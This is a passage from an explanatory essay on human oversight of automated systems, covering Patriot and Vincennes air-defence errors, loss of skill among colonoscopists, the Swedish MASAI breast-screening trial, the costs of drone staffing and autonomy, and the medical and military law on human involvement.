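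Michael Vane, the general who commissioned Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to doubt that any training would be adequate for it. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but the war also showed that tighter human control could keep Patriot from firing in time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force let Patriot fire only with its specific permission. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to reach its target, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), so there would often have been no time to ask. Hawley thinks the rule effectively put Patriot out of action, and that it did no harm only because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to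 stop.

### The Vincennes: accurate data, wrong decision

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The Aegis system's measurements were correct, but the crew misread them.

According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain, who had the authority to decide, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, roughly three minutes after the first detection. He was also directing the fight with the boats, and when the aircraft came within ten miles he had less than a minute left.

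The crew began to believe it faced an F-14 when it picked up a military transponder signal. The operator had pointed his equipment at the Iranian airport, which both airliners and fighters used, and did not move it as the airliner flew away, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The signal never appeared again, and one officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but most of the team kept treating it as an F-14.

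In the last half-minute, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same information on his console but passed on the report without checking. The medical experts who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that don't fit.

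Senior officers disagreed about how much this error mattered. The head of Central Command thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably wasn't decisive, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude.

In another explanation, the computer contributed more to the error. According to an account quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the captain asked about the aircraft by a track number that the system had since reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. If so, he received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. However, the source is weak, and the investigation did not explain the altitude error this way. Aegis also had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, although Kahn and colleagues say it had. The investigation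 says that the system was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It measured the airliner's position and altitude accurately and left the identification to the crew.

A general instruction to trust or distrust automation would have failed in one of these two cases, because trusting the machine's altitude reading might have saved the airliner and distrusting Patriot's classification might have saved the Tornado. The crews needed to know which outputs were measurements and which were guesses.

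Newer equipment has not removed this problem. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that identification equipment and the data network had been failing for weeks, and that the ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. It also reports that somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's watch officer gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes.

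### Loss of skill

A supervisor who takes over needs the skill to do the machine's job, but may lose that skill by leaving the job to the machine. Some direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

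The study compared two periods and was not randomised. The season had changed between them, and the patients and other habits at the centres may have differed too. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors who were beginners and found better results among those who had trained with AI. The software may help novices learn what to look for and still weaken that skill in experts who rely on it.

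If the Polish decline is real, it should worry anyone who plans to rely on human supervisors. These doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves, and the software only pointed things out. A person who watches a machine do the whole task gets much less practice. Bainbridge warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant bring skills from years of manual work, which later generations will not have had the chance to learn. Supervision in a hospital or an army could therefore be satisfactory at first and get worse as experienced staff retire.

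Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. A clinic could similarly have doctors do some colonoscopies without software. An air-defence crew can't practise on real attacks, and a simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers thought of. Patriot's later training includes incidents like those of 2003, but Hawley reports that crews in tests still make similar mistakes when events depart from the script. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable machines may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

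### Should supervisors watch the system instead of each decision?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest. He wants commanders and designers to decide in advance how much risk of killing civilians they will accept to avoid missing a threat. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift from the expected pattern of engagements, instead of second-guessing each one.

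In Santoro's example, a soldier uses a white van's movements, timing and distance from known threats to judge whether it carries explosives. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. He also argues that if the situation is too new for a model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. This second claim is doubtful, because a program can force an unfamiliar situation into a familiar category, as happened with the Tornado, while a person sometimes recognises that the situation is new.

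Bainbridge had reached a similar view for a different reason. When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, a supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results as a whole seem acceptable.

One objection to having supervisors watch for unusual patterns is that individual errors go uncorrected. A supervisor would have had no pattern to see before Patriot killed the Tornado's crew. Commanders responded to that accident by changing the whole system, putting the launchers on standby, but the second accident happened under the new procedure.

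This kind of supervision works better when there are more decisions to check. Suppose a software fault doubles the share of bad prescription renewals from 1% to 2%. In an audit of 1,000 renewals, the expected number of bad ones would rise from 10 to 20, which an attentive auditor would probably notice. In 11 missile launches, the same increase in the error rate would raise the expected number of errors from 0.11 to 0.22, which no supervisor could detect.

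An army could avoid this problem by counting misclassifications instead of launches. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. Each time the software labelled one of them a missile, the Army could have counted the error even if nobody fired. Such a count might have shown, before the Tornado took off, that the criteria were too broad, but a crew could not have used it to tell whether the symbol on its screen was one of the errors.

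In arguing against individual overrides, Santoro assumes that the operator is under extreme time pressure and knows no more than the system does. Neither condition applies to a doctor who has days to review a prescription and can ask the patient about new symptoms. Clinics can therefore audit the software for general faults and still have doctors check individual renewals, starting with medicines such as blood thinners, where a mistake can do serious harm before the next audit.

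## What does each arrangement cost?

A clinic that has doctors check every prescription renewal pays for more of their time than one that audits only a sample, but the clinic that audits needs better evidence that the software is safe. Keeping a person involved takes that person's time, makes a patient or machine wait for them, and requires communications and training that keep them able to act. Removing the person requires testing the system first.

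| Arrangement | Person's time | Delay | Connection and training | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Some for every decision | Until the person is free | A link that works for every decision | Least, if the person really catches errors |
| Human on the loop | A whole shift, even if nothing goes wrong | None, unless the person steps in | A constant link, and practice for rare failures | More, because the machine acts first |
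| Human-aided | Only the cases passed on, often the hardest | Only for those cases | Practice on easy cases as well as hard ones | Both the decisions and the rule for passing cases on |
| Fully automated | Audits and maintenance | Almost none | Little | Most |

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence on the person's time comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial whose interim results were given earlier. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full trial, which randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

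For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the image themselves. They were told to call back every woman in roughly the top 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. A radiologist read every woman's images, and the software decided alone only whether a second radiologist would read them too.

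*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. It adds the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
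| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' readings fell by 44.2%, close to the most this arrangement could save, since one person still read every mammogram. The trial's target was to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the target but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial also didn't measure deaths, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, though none of those was of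 the lowest grade.

### How much is a radiologist's minute worth?

A 44% cut in readings reduces radiologists' total work by much less. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and found that reading screening mammograms took only 9% of their radiologists' time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5% of that total time, or the work of about three full-time radiologists nationwide. The actual saving may be smaller, because the estimate allows a minute per reading and the measured median was 25 seconds.

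Assessing a woman who has been called back takes a radiologist about an hour. If AI saves one minute per mammogram, one additional callback for every 60 women screened cancels the saving. In the MASAI trial, AI avoided 48,444 readings and led to 83 additional callbacks. At Norwegian speeds of about a minute per reading and an hour per callback, it would have saved about 807 hours of reading and added about 83 hours of assessment.

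Estimates of the cost of having a person read a mammogram differ about fivefold. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, put it at £25.11 in their model of British screening. They put AI at £5.91 per mammogram, of which £2.02 is for the licence and the rest is for computing, governance and staff oversight. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, a model of the English programme, uses £4.83 for a human reading. The table combines each human figure with the £5.91 for AI and leaves out the extra reading needed when two readers disagree.

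| Who reads the mammogram | If a human reading costs £25.11 | If a human reading costs £4.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | £50.22 | £9.66 |
| One radiologist and AI | £31.02 | £10.74 |
| AI alone | £5.91 | £5.91 |

Replacing one radiologist saves £19 per mammogram if a reading is priced at the higher figure, but costs £1 more than keeping both at the lower one. The lower price is easier to believe. Hill and Roadevin start from an average radiologist's salary of £113,962, or about £90 an hour over a Norwegian working year. At that rate, the higher price of £25.11 would pay for nearly 17 minutes of a radiologist's time. Their adjustments for locum staff and disagreements between readers hardly explain a price that high. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* assumes 29 women an hour and arrives at €2.70 per reading.

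Hill and Roadevin calculate that replacing one of the two readers with AI would save £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited for screening, and replacing both would save £160. Both figures are probably too high. In their model, the estimated effect of replacing both readers on women's health ranges from a small loss to a small gain, so the case for doing it rests almost entirely on money. Keeping both readers and adding AI would cost £317,423 for each additional year of life in full health, while the British health service usually pays up to about £20,000. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, another modelling study, reached a similar figure of $303,279.

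Radiologists find the fewest cancers per reading in low-risk mammograms. In MASAI's interim results, they found six cancers among 30,464 women with risk scores of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 readings. Finding one such cancer would cost about £25,000 at £4.83 a reading and about £127,000 at £25.11.

### Waiting for a person

Britain's shortage of radiologists is getting worse. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, puts the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, and projects that it will reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. According to the college's accompanying statement, *‘Alarm bells should be ringing’*, 940,900 scan results in England took longer than a month in 2025. Eight in ten heads of radiology departments said they had seen patients get worse because of staff shortages. The college adds that each month's delay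 in starting cancer treatment can raise the risk of death by around 10%.

Reading a scan takes minutes, so nearly all of a month's delay is time spent in the queue. A small saving of reading time can therefore shorten the wait a lot. A department that receives 1,020 scans a week and can read 1,000 adds 20 to its backlog every week. If software took over 5% of the scans, 969 would remain, and the backlog would shrink by 31 a week.

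British hospitals have seen little of this benefit. Three-quarters of radiology departments now use AI, and more than half use it to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those say it has had no effect on their workload. One likely reason is that a radiologist still has to read and sign every report. Complex scans also increased by 9% between 2024 and 2025, while the workforce grew by 4.3%, so even a one-off saving of 5% in workload would be gone in about a year.

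Automation also creates work that takes up some of the time it saves. If software clears the normal chest X-rays, radiologists are left with the difficult ones, which Nash and colleagues expect to tire them and cause more mistakes. They suggest more frequent breaks or putting some normal scans back on the list, both of which take time. Patients may also have a legal right to refuse a fully automated report, in which case a hospital would have to keep a second procedure for them. Audits add work too. In the earlier example of a hospital whose software clears 469 of 1,000 X-rays, having radiologists reread one in ten of those would return 47 scans to the worklist.

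### Eye tests without a specialist

Most autonomous eye screening tests don't need a specialist's time, and American insurers pay for them separately. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, paid about $45 per test in 2022 under a billing code introduced in 2021. The clinic has to use these payments to cover the camera, the member of staff who takes the photographs and the software company's fee. A practice with many diabetic patients can spread the cost of the camera over thousands of tests, while a small one may lose money on each test.

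A specialist who no longer examines healthy eyes can see more patients who need treatment. Abràmoff, whose company makes the software, and his colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2023, at a retina clinic in Bangladesh. On some days, diabetic patients whom the software cleared could leave without seeing the specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 patient visits per specialist hour on those days, about 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on other days. A clinic where most patients have eye disease would gain less, because the software would clear fewer of them.

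### Testing before the person leaves

MASAI also shows that testing whether a hospital can do with fewer people takes many participants and years of work. Because interval cancers are rare, the researchers needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase, and nearly five years passed between the first enrolment and the final results. Ruling out a 10% increase would take roughly four times as many women, since the required number grows with the inverse square of the margin. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of the software, so a hospital that buys a later version has to decide how much of this evidence still applies. Hovda and colleagues add that each hospital needs its own validation, pilot testing and quality checks, which take up the time of already scarce radiologists, physicists and computer staff.

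Testing is mostly a fixed cost, whereas a human check costs something each time. Suppose showing that software can work alone costs £10 million. British screening programmes perform almost two million mammograms a year, so this would add about £5 to each in the first year. For an operation that surgeons perform 10,000 times a year, it would add £1,000. Full automation is therefore easiest to justify for frequent, uniform decisions, even if the software for rarer ones is equally good.

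This problem is harder for armies. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb used earlier for Utah's acne pilot, a new version of the Patriot system would have to track 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake before the Army could be confident that it was safer. Recorded radar data could supply many of those flights cheaply, but would not include new enemy tactics.

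### Why an unmanned aircraft needs so many people

Unmanned aircraft need a large staff on the ground. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, compared with fewer than 100 for a mission by an F-16 fighter. The comparison slightly overstates the drone's relative staffing needs, because a fighter's mission lasts only a few hours.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, or about five after leave and training. A Predator drone has two such seats, one for the pilot and one for the sensor operator. It also needs analysts to watch the video, a second crew near the runway, technicians for the satellite link, and mechanics for several aircraft, since one has to fly out while another returns. Only some of these people make decisions about the use of force, and automating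 those decisions would leave the mechanics' work unchanged.

Galdorisi and Volner (2018), in *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ*, a paper from a US Navy research centre, call personnel the biggest part of the total cost of owning any military system. They say that the American military has sought more autonomy for unmanned systems for this reason. The largest savings would come from letting one operator handle several aircraft. Robotics researchers estimate the possible number, called the fan-out, as follows:

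fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If a drone can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can deal with five others in the meantime. The fan-out, or the total number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6.

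This assumes that each drone gets attention as soon as it needs it. But the operator may be busy with another drone, miss the request, or need time to remember what this one was doing. The formula should therefore add waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits three minutes, the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) included such delays in a simulation of unmanned aircraft, the predicted number per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the aircraft were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

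Averages also leave out the worst moments, such as when all six drones find something at once and the last one waits ten minutes. The formula gives a different answer for each task. An operator who spends 30 minutes watching a house and consulting a lawyer before a strike has a fan-out of 10 ÷ 30 + 1, or about 1.3. One person can therefore supervise several drones on patrol but can carefully judge only one attack at a time. A commander who uses the patrol figure to assign six drones to each operator also limits how much thought each attack will get.

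### A better link or a smarter drone?

When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, an army can pay to keep the pilot connected, for example by optical fibre, or pay for software that finishes the attack. Prices for both vary with range and order size, so they are hard to compare directly. Auterion's contract for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine was reportedly worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

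It is easier to calculate the most that either solution is worth. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and succeeds 30% of the time, the middle of the Royal United Services Institute's range. Each success then costs about $1,670 in drones. If a fibre or a guidance kit raised the success rate to 75%, an army could pay up to $750 extra per drone without increasing the cost of each success. If ordinary drones succeed only 15% of the time, as Bondar's figures suggest, it could pay up to $2,000 extra. A $1,500 kit is therefore worth buying only where jamming is heavy, unless the army also counts the pilots' time and the danger they face on each additional flight.

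### Who pays and who saves?

The organisation that saves money by removing a person often doesn't pay for the resulting mistakes. If screening software raises more false alarms, the burden falls on the women and the clinics that examine them. MIMS's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* quotes researchers in Singapore who regard false alarms as both an ethical and an economic barrier to fully automated screening. If the software misses a cancer, the patient suffers most, and an insurer or the health service pays for the later treatment. Nash and colleagues report that Britain has not settled whether the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible.

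Savings can also go to somebody other than the buyer. An American clinic that pays for eye screening may prevent blindness years later, when the patient may have a different insurer. A British hospital that saves radiologists' time is unlikely to cut its payroll, because it has too few radiologists. Its quickest way to save money would be to send fewer scans to private companies, a practice that cost the country £241 million in 2025. Otherwise, the benefit goes to patients, who wait less.

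Buyers and victims are more clearly separate in war than in medicine. The three airmen whom the US Army's Patriot batteries killed in 2003 belonged to the Royal Air Force and the US Navy. Civilians near a target have even less influence over what an army buys. An army that compares only the costs of salaries and equipment ignores the losses of people outside it and may automate too much.

Hospitals can make the opposite mistake and keep humans too involved. If software misses a cancer, the result could be a lawsuit and a newspaper story, but if a cancer grows while a scan waits a month for a radiologist, the harm may never be traced to the delay. A manager who fears blame therefore has a reason to have a radiologist read every scan, even if patients would be safer with a faster report from a machine.

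## What does the law allow?

Laws on automated systems can require a person to take part, a system to achieve a result, or someone to follow a procedure. Britain requires a trained person to evaluate every X-ray. American law requires the maker of a medical device to show that it is reasonably safe and effective. The law of war requires states to review a new weapon's legality before they adopt it. Only the first kind of law obliges a hospital or an army to keep a human in or on the loop, and such laws are less common than the public debate suggests.

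### American device law

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The evidence the agency requires depends on the device's risk. Most makers of AI devices only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. These rules don't require a doctor to check the output, so the agency could authorise IDx-DR to screen eyes on its own.

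The authorisation covers only the use that the maker has described. A company that sells software to help radiologists find fractures can't start advertising it as a replacement for radiologists without a new authorisation, which would require evidence of how the software performs alone.

Involving a doctor can also exempt software from FDA regulation. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must advise a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. A program that analyses X-rays can't qualify, but one that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a diagnosis may. The FDA's 2022 guidance expected such software to offer a list of options, but in January 2026 the agency relaxed its reading of the exemption and now tolerates a single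 recommendation where only one would be clinically appropriate.

The exemption assumes that a doctor who can review the basis for advice will notice when the advice is wrong. The trials give this little support. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial could see the AI's sources and still corrected only a third of its errors. The doctor's review is a weak substitute for the testing by the regulator that Congress let it replace.

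Generative AI fits poorly within device law because the FDA judges a device against a stated purpose, while a chatbot can answer almost any medical question and may answer the same one differently the next day. In 2026 the agency asked for comments on a proposal for regulating medical devices that use generative AI. One approach under discussion is competence testing, in which software would have to do a job competently on a broad set of test cases, much as doctors take exams.

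The value of such a test would depend on its cases. Written cases like those in Goh and colleagues' trial can't show whether software would gather the relevant facts from a patient by itself. New doctors have to work under supervision for years, however well they do in written exams, and a regulator could require the same of software.

### Licences to practise medicine

The FDA regulates products, while US states decide who may practise medicine. A state licenses people who have a medical degree, supervised training and passing exam results, and its medical board can revoke the licence. Software can't hold such a licence, so Utah had to waive some of its rules before a chatbot could renew prescriptions. Federal law also requires prescriptions to come from a licensed practitioner. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 would let AI qualify as one if the state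 agreed and the FDA had authorised the software.

The American Medical Association (AMA) took the opposite position in November 2026, when it adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. The AMA represents people whose work the software might replace, and its policies don't bind any state. But licensing only people has a justification beyond self-interest. A board that suspends a careless doctor also warns other doctors, who have careers to lose. A state can withdraw a program too, but that may be a weaker warning, because a company may accept losing one market as a normal part of business.

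Some states require a human to make certain medical decisions. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary. Software may still approve treatments alone, so the law requires a human only for the answer that could harm the patient. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, though therapists may use it for administrative work.

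### A signature on every X-ray

In Britain, radiation safety law stops software from reporting chest X-rays on its own. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require hospitals to make sure that somebody evaluates and records the result of each exposure. The regulations call that person an operator. An operator must have adequate training and can't be software, but doesn't have to be a radiologist. Trained radiographers report many British X-rays.

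The rule covers X-rays, CT scans and nuclear medicine, but not ultrasound or MRI, which use no ionising radiation. Its scope therefore has little to do with how hard an image is to read. It would not stop a hospital from using software to clear normal MRI scans, even though an MRI scan is usually more complex than a chest X-ray.

The regulations also don't specify how long the operator must look. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, software cleared 469 as normal. An operator who spent five seconds on each of those 469 would sign every report in about 39 minutes. A regulator might object to such haste but couldn't detect it from the signatures alone.

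### European rules on data and AI

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automated report that ends the search for a patient's cancer probably counts as such a decision. When the decision uses health data, the GDPR allows exceptions only if the patient explicitly consents or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the patient must have suitable safeguards, which normally include a way to have a person review the decision and a way to contest it.

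Article 22 can allow a system in which software decides most cases and a person reviews those that patients contest. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a hospital could not avoid Article 22 by having a doctor approve every result without looking. In 2025 Britain passed a law replacing its version of the article. The law loosens the rule for most data but keeps strict conditions for health data. Under it, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

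Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include most medical software that needs an outside body's approval before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

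Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a doctor to approve each result. The Act requires human confirmation of each result only when a system remotely identifies people by face or other bodily features. Two people must then normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a medical device, it may be enough to have a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Makers of software that works alone will argue that regular audits and an off switch are also enough. The clause on automation bias is the least convincing part of the article, because flawed advice lowered the scores of the Pakistani doctors who had taken a course on AI, even though they knew about such errors.

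These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency patients, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Until then, the older rules on medical devices govern the software. They require clinical evidence but not human involvement. Oxipit obtained its certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays under these older rules.

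### Who is liable when the software is wrong?

An injured patient who sues a doctor must generally prove that the doctor did something no reasonably competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. The same test applies when the doctor uses software. The table shows how it would probably apply in three situations. Courts have decided few such cases, so lawyers mostly reason from older ones about drugs, laboratory tests and simpler machines.

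| What happened | Doctor and hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed wrong advice | Liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error | Possibly liable if the software was defective or its warnings inadequate |
| The doctor overrode correct advice | Liable if rejecting it was unreasonable, and the stored advice helps to prove this | Rarely liable, since the software was right |
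| The doctor never saw the output | The doctor is hard to blame, but the hospital may have chosen, installed or audited the software carelessly | The most exposed, since nobody else made the decision |

The second situation worries radiologists most. In a 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, American adults acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Radiologists who fear a lawsuit therefore have a reason to act on flags they believe are wrong. The programs in the Japanese lung screening study raised so many false alarms that radiologists would harm patients if they called back everyone flagged in order to be legally safe.

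Some countries weaken this incentive. Sweden, where the MASAI trial took place, compensates patients for avoidable injuries without making them prove anyone was at fault. Radiologists there could dismiss most of the software's highest-risk warnings without giving a future plaintiff much evidence to use against them.

American makers of medical products have traditionally relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a company that adequately warns the doctor about a product's risks has usually met its duty to the patient. That defence is weaker if no doctor sees the system's output. Approval through the FDA's most demanding route can also block many lawsuits under state law, but most AI devices reached the market by easier routes that give much less protection.

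European makers face a stricter rule for products sold from 9 December 2026. A new product liability directive expressly counts software as a product, so a patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

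Groups representing American hospitals and doctors asked the FDA in October to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups argued that the companies making these devices are best equipped to evaluate them.

This is plainly true of the model itself, since a family doctor can't test a language model on 10,000 cases or find out what a new version has changed. But the maker doesn't control how a hospital uses the product, whether the hospital connects the right patient records, or how many results it expects one doctor to check in an hour. It makes sense for each party to answer for the part it controls. The FDA can make developers supply evidence and monitor their products, but it doesn't decide who pays damages,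 which is mostly up to state law and courts.

### Does the law of war require a person?

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its rules on human oversight will cover a program that reads X-rays but not one that aims missiles. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs weapons. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

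Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are steps to limit that harm. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

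These rules apply to people and their decisions more than to outcomes, because words such as "expected", "anticipates" and "feasible" refer to what a person could know beforehand. A commander who bombs an ammunition store after careful checks may have acted lawfully even if the bomb kills a family hiding inside, while one who shells a town at random has broken the law even if the shells hit only a tank. Outcomes matter more when lawyers judge the weapon itself, because the law bans any weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military target. A program that confuses trucks with buses often enough could fail that test however careful its operators are.

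Governments disagree about whether a person must make these judgements for each attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the duties fall on people, so a weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements, and that a commander may use it if they can reasonably expect a lawful result. Supporters of meaningful human control reply that somebody has to judge close to the time of the attack, because proportionality weighs lives against military advantage and both can change within minutes. The treaty does not specify how close to the attack that judgement must be.

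The answer matters for a munition such as the Harpy, whose user can judge the likely harm to civilians in the whole area beforehand but can't cancel the attack later. The duty to cancel has never outlawed weapons that can't be recalled, such as artillery shells. But a shell lands within a minute or two, and the case for relying on the original judgement weakens as the flight gets longer.

Human approval doesn't make an attack lawful either. If the target data for the school in Minab were ten years out of date, a court would ask whether the planners had done everything feasible to verify them, however many officers had approved the strike. Better software could make this duty stricter. Planners might reasonably skip comparing old and new satellite images of thousands of buildings if each comparison took a person a day, but skipping this check would be much harder to excuse if a program could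 make each comparison in seconds. The law of war could therefore come to require a machine's check as well as a person's, and medical negligence law could do the same once most competent doctors use AI.

### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, or adopts a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but has required its own legal reviews since 1974.

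An Article 36 review could stop a weapon that nobody can aim, but it doesn't determine how many people must supervise one that passes. Each state reviews its own weapons and needn't publish the result, and few have publicly described their procedures. Article 36 was written when weapons changed little after leaving the factory. A software update can now change what a drone recognises as a tank, and the treaty doesn't define how large a change requires a new review.

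It is unclear whether targeting software needs a legal review. A program such as Maven doesn't fire anything, so a state could treat it as ordinary office software. But it can influence who dies more than the choice of missile does, which is a good reason to count it as a means or method of warfare.

### Suing over a mistake in war

Civilians harmed by a military error are much less likely to be compensated than patients harmed by a medical one. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' relatives sued the United States and several companies that had helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992. American law doesn't let people sue the government over the combat activities of its forces in wartime, and the court extended this protection to the manufacturers. In 1996, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court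 of Justice, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

Criminal law seldom fills this gap. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and an officer who trusted a faulty program has neither. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but software can't commit a crime and isn't legally a subordinate. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, but victims can rarely enforce this without another government's help.

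A hospital that removes a doctor from a decision may expose itself or its supplier to lawsuits, but removing a soldier does little to change an army's liability for damages, since in most cases nobody could have sued it even when a soldier made the decision.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without an act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The current public version dates from January 2023.

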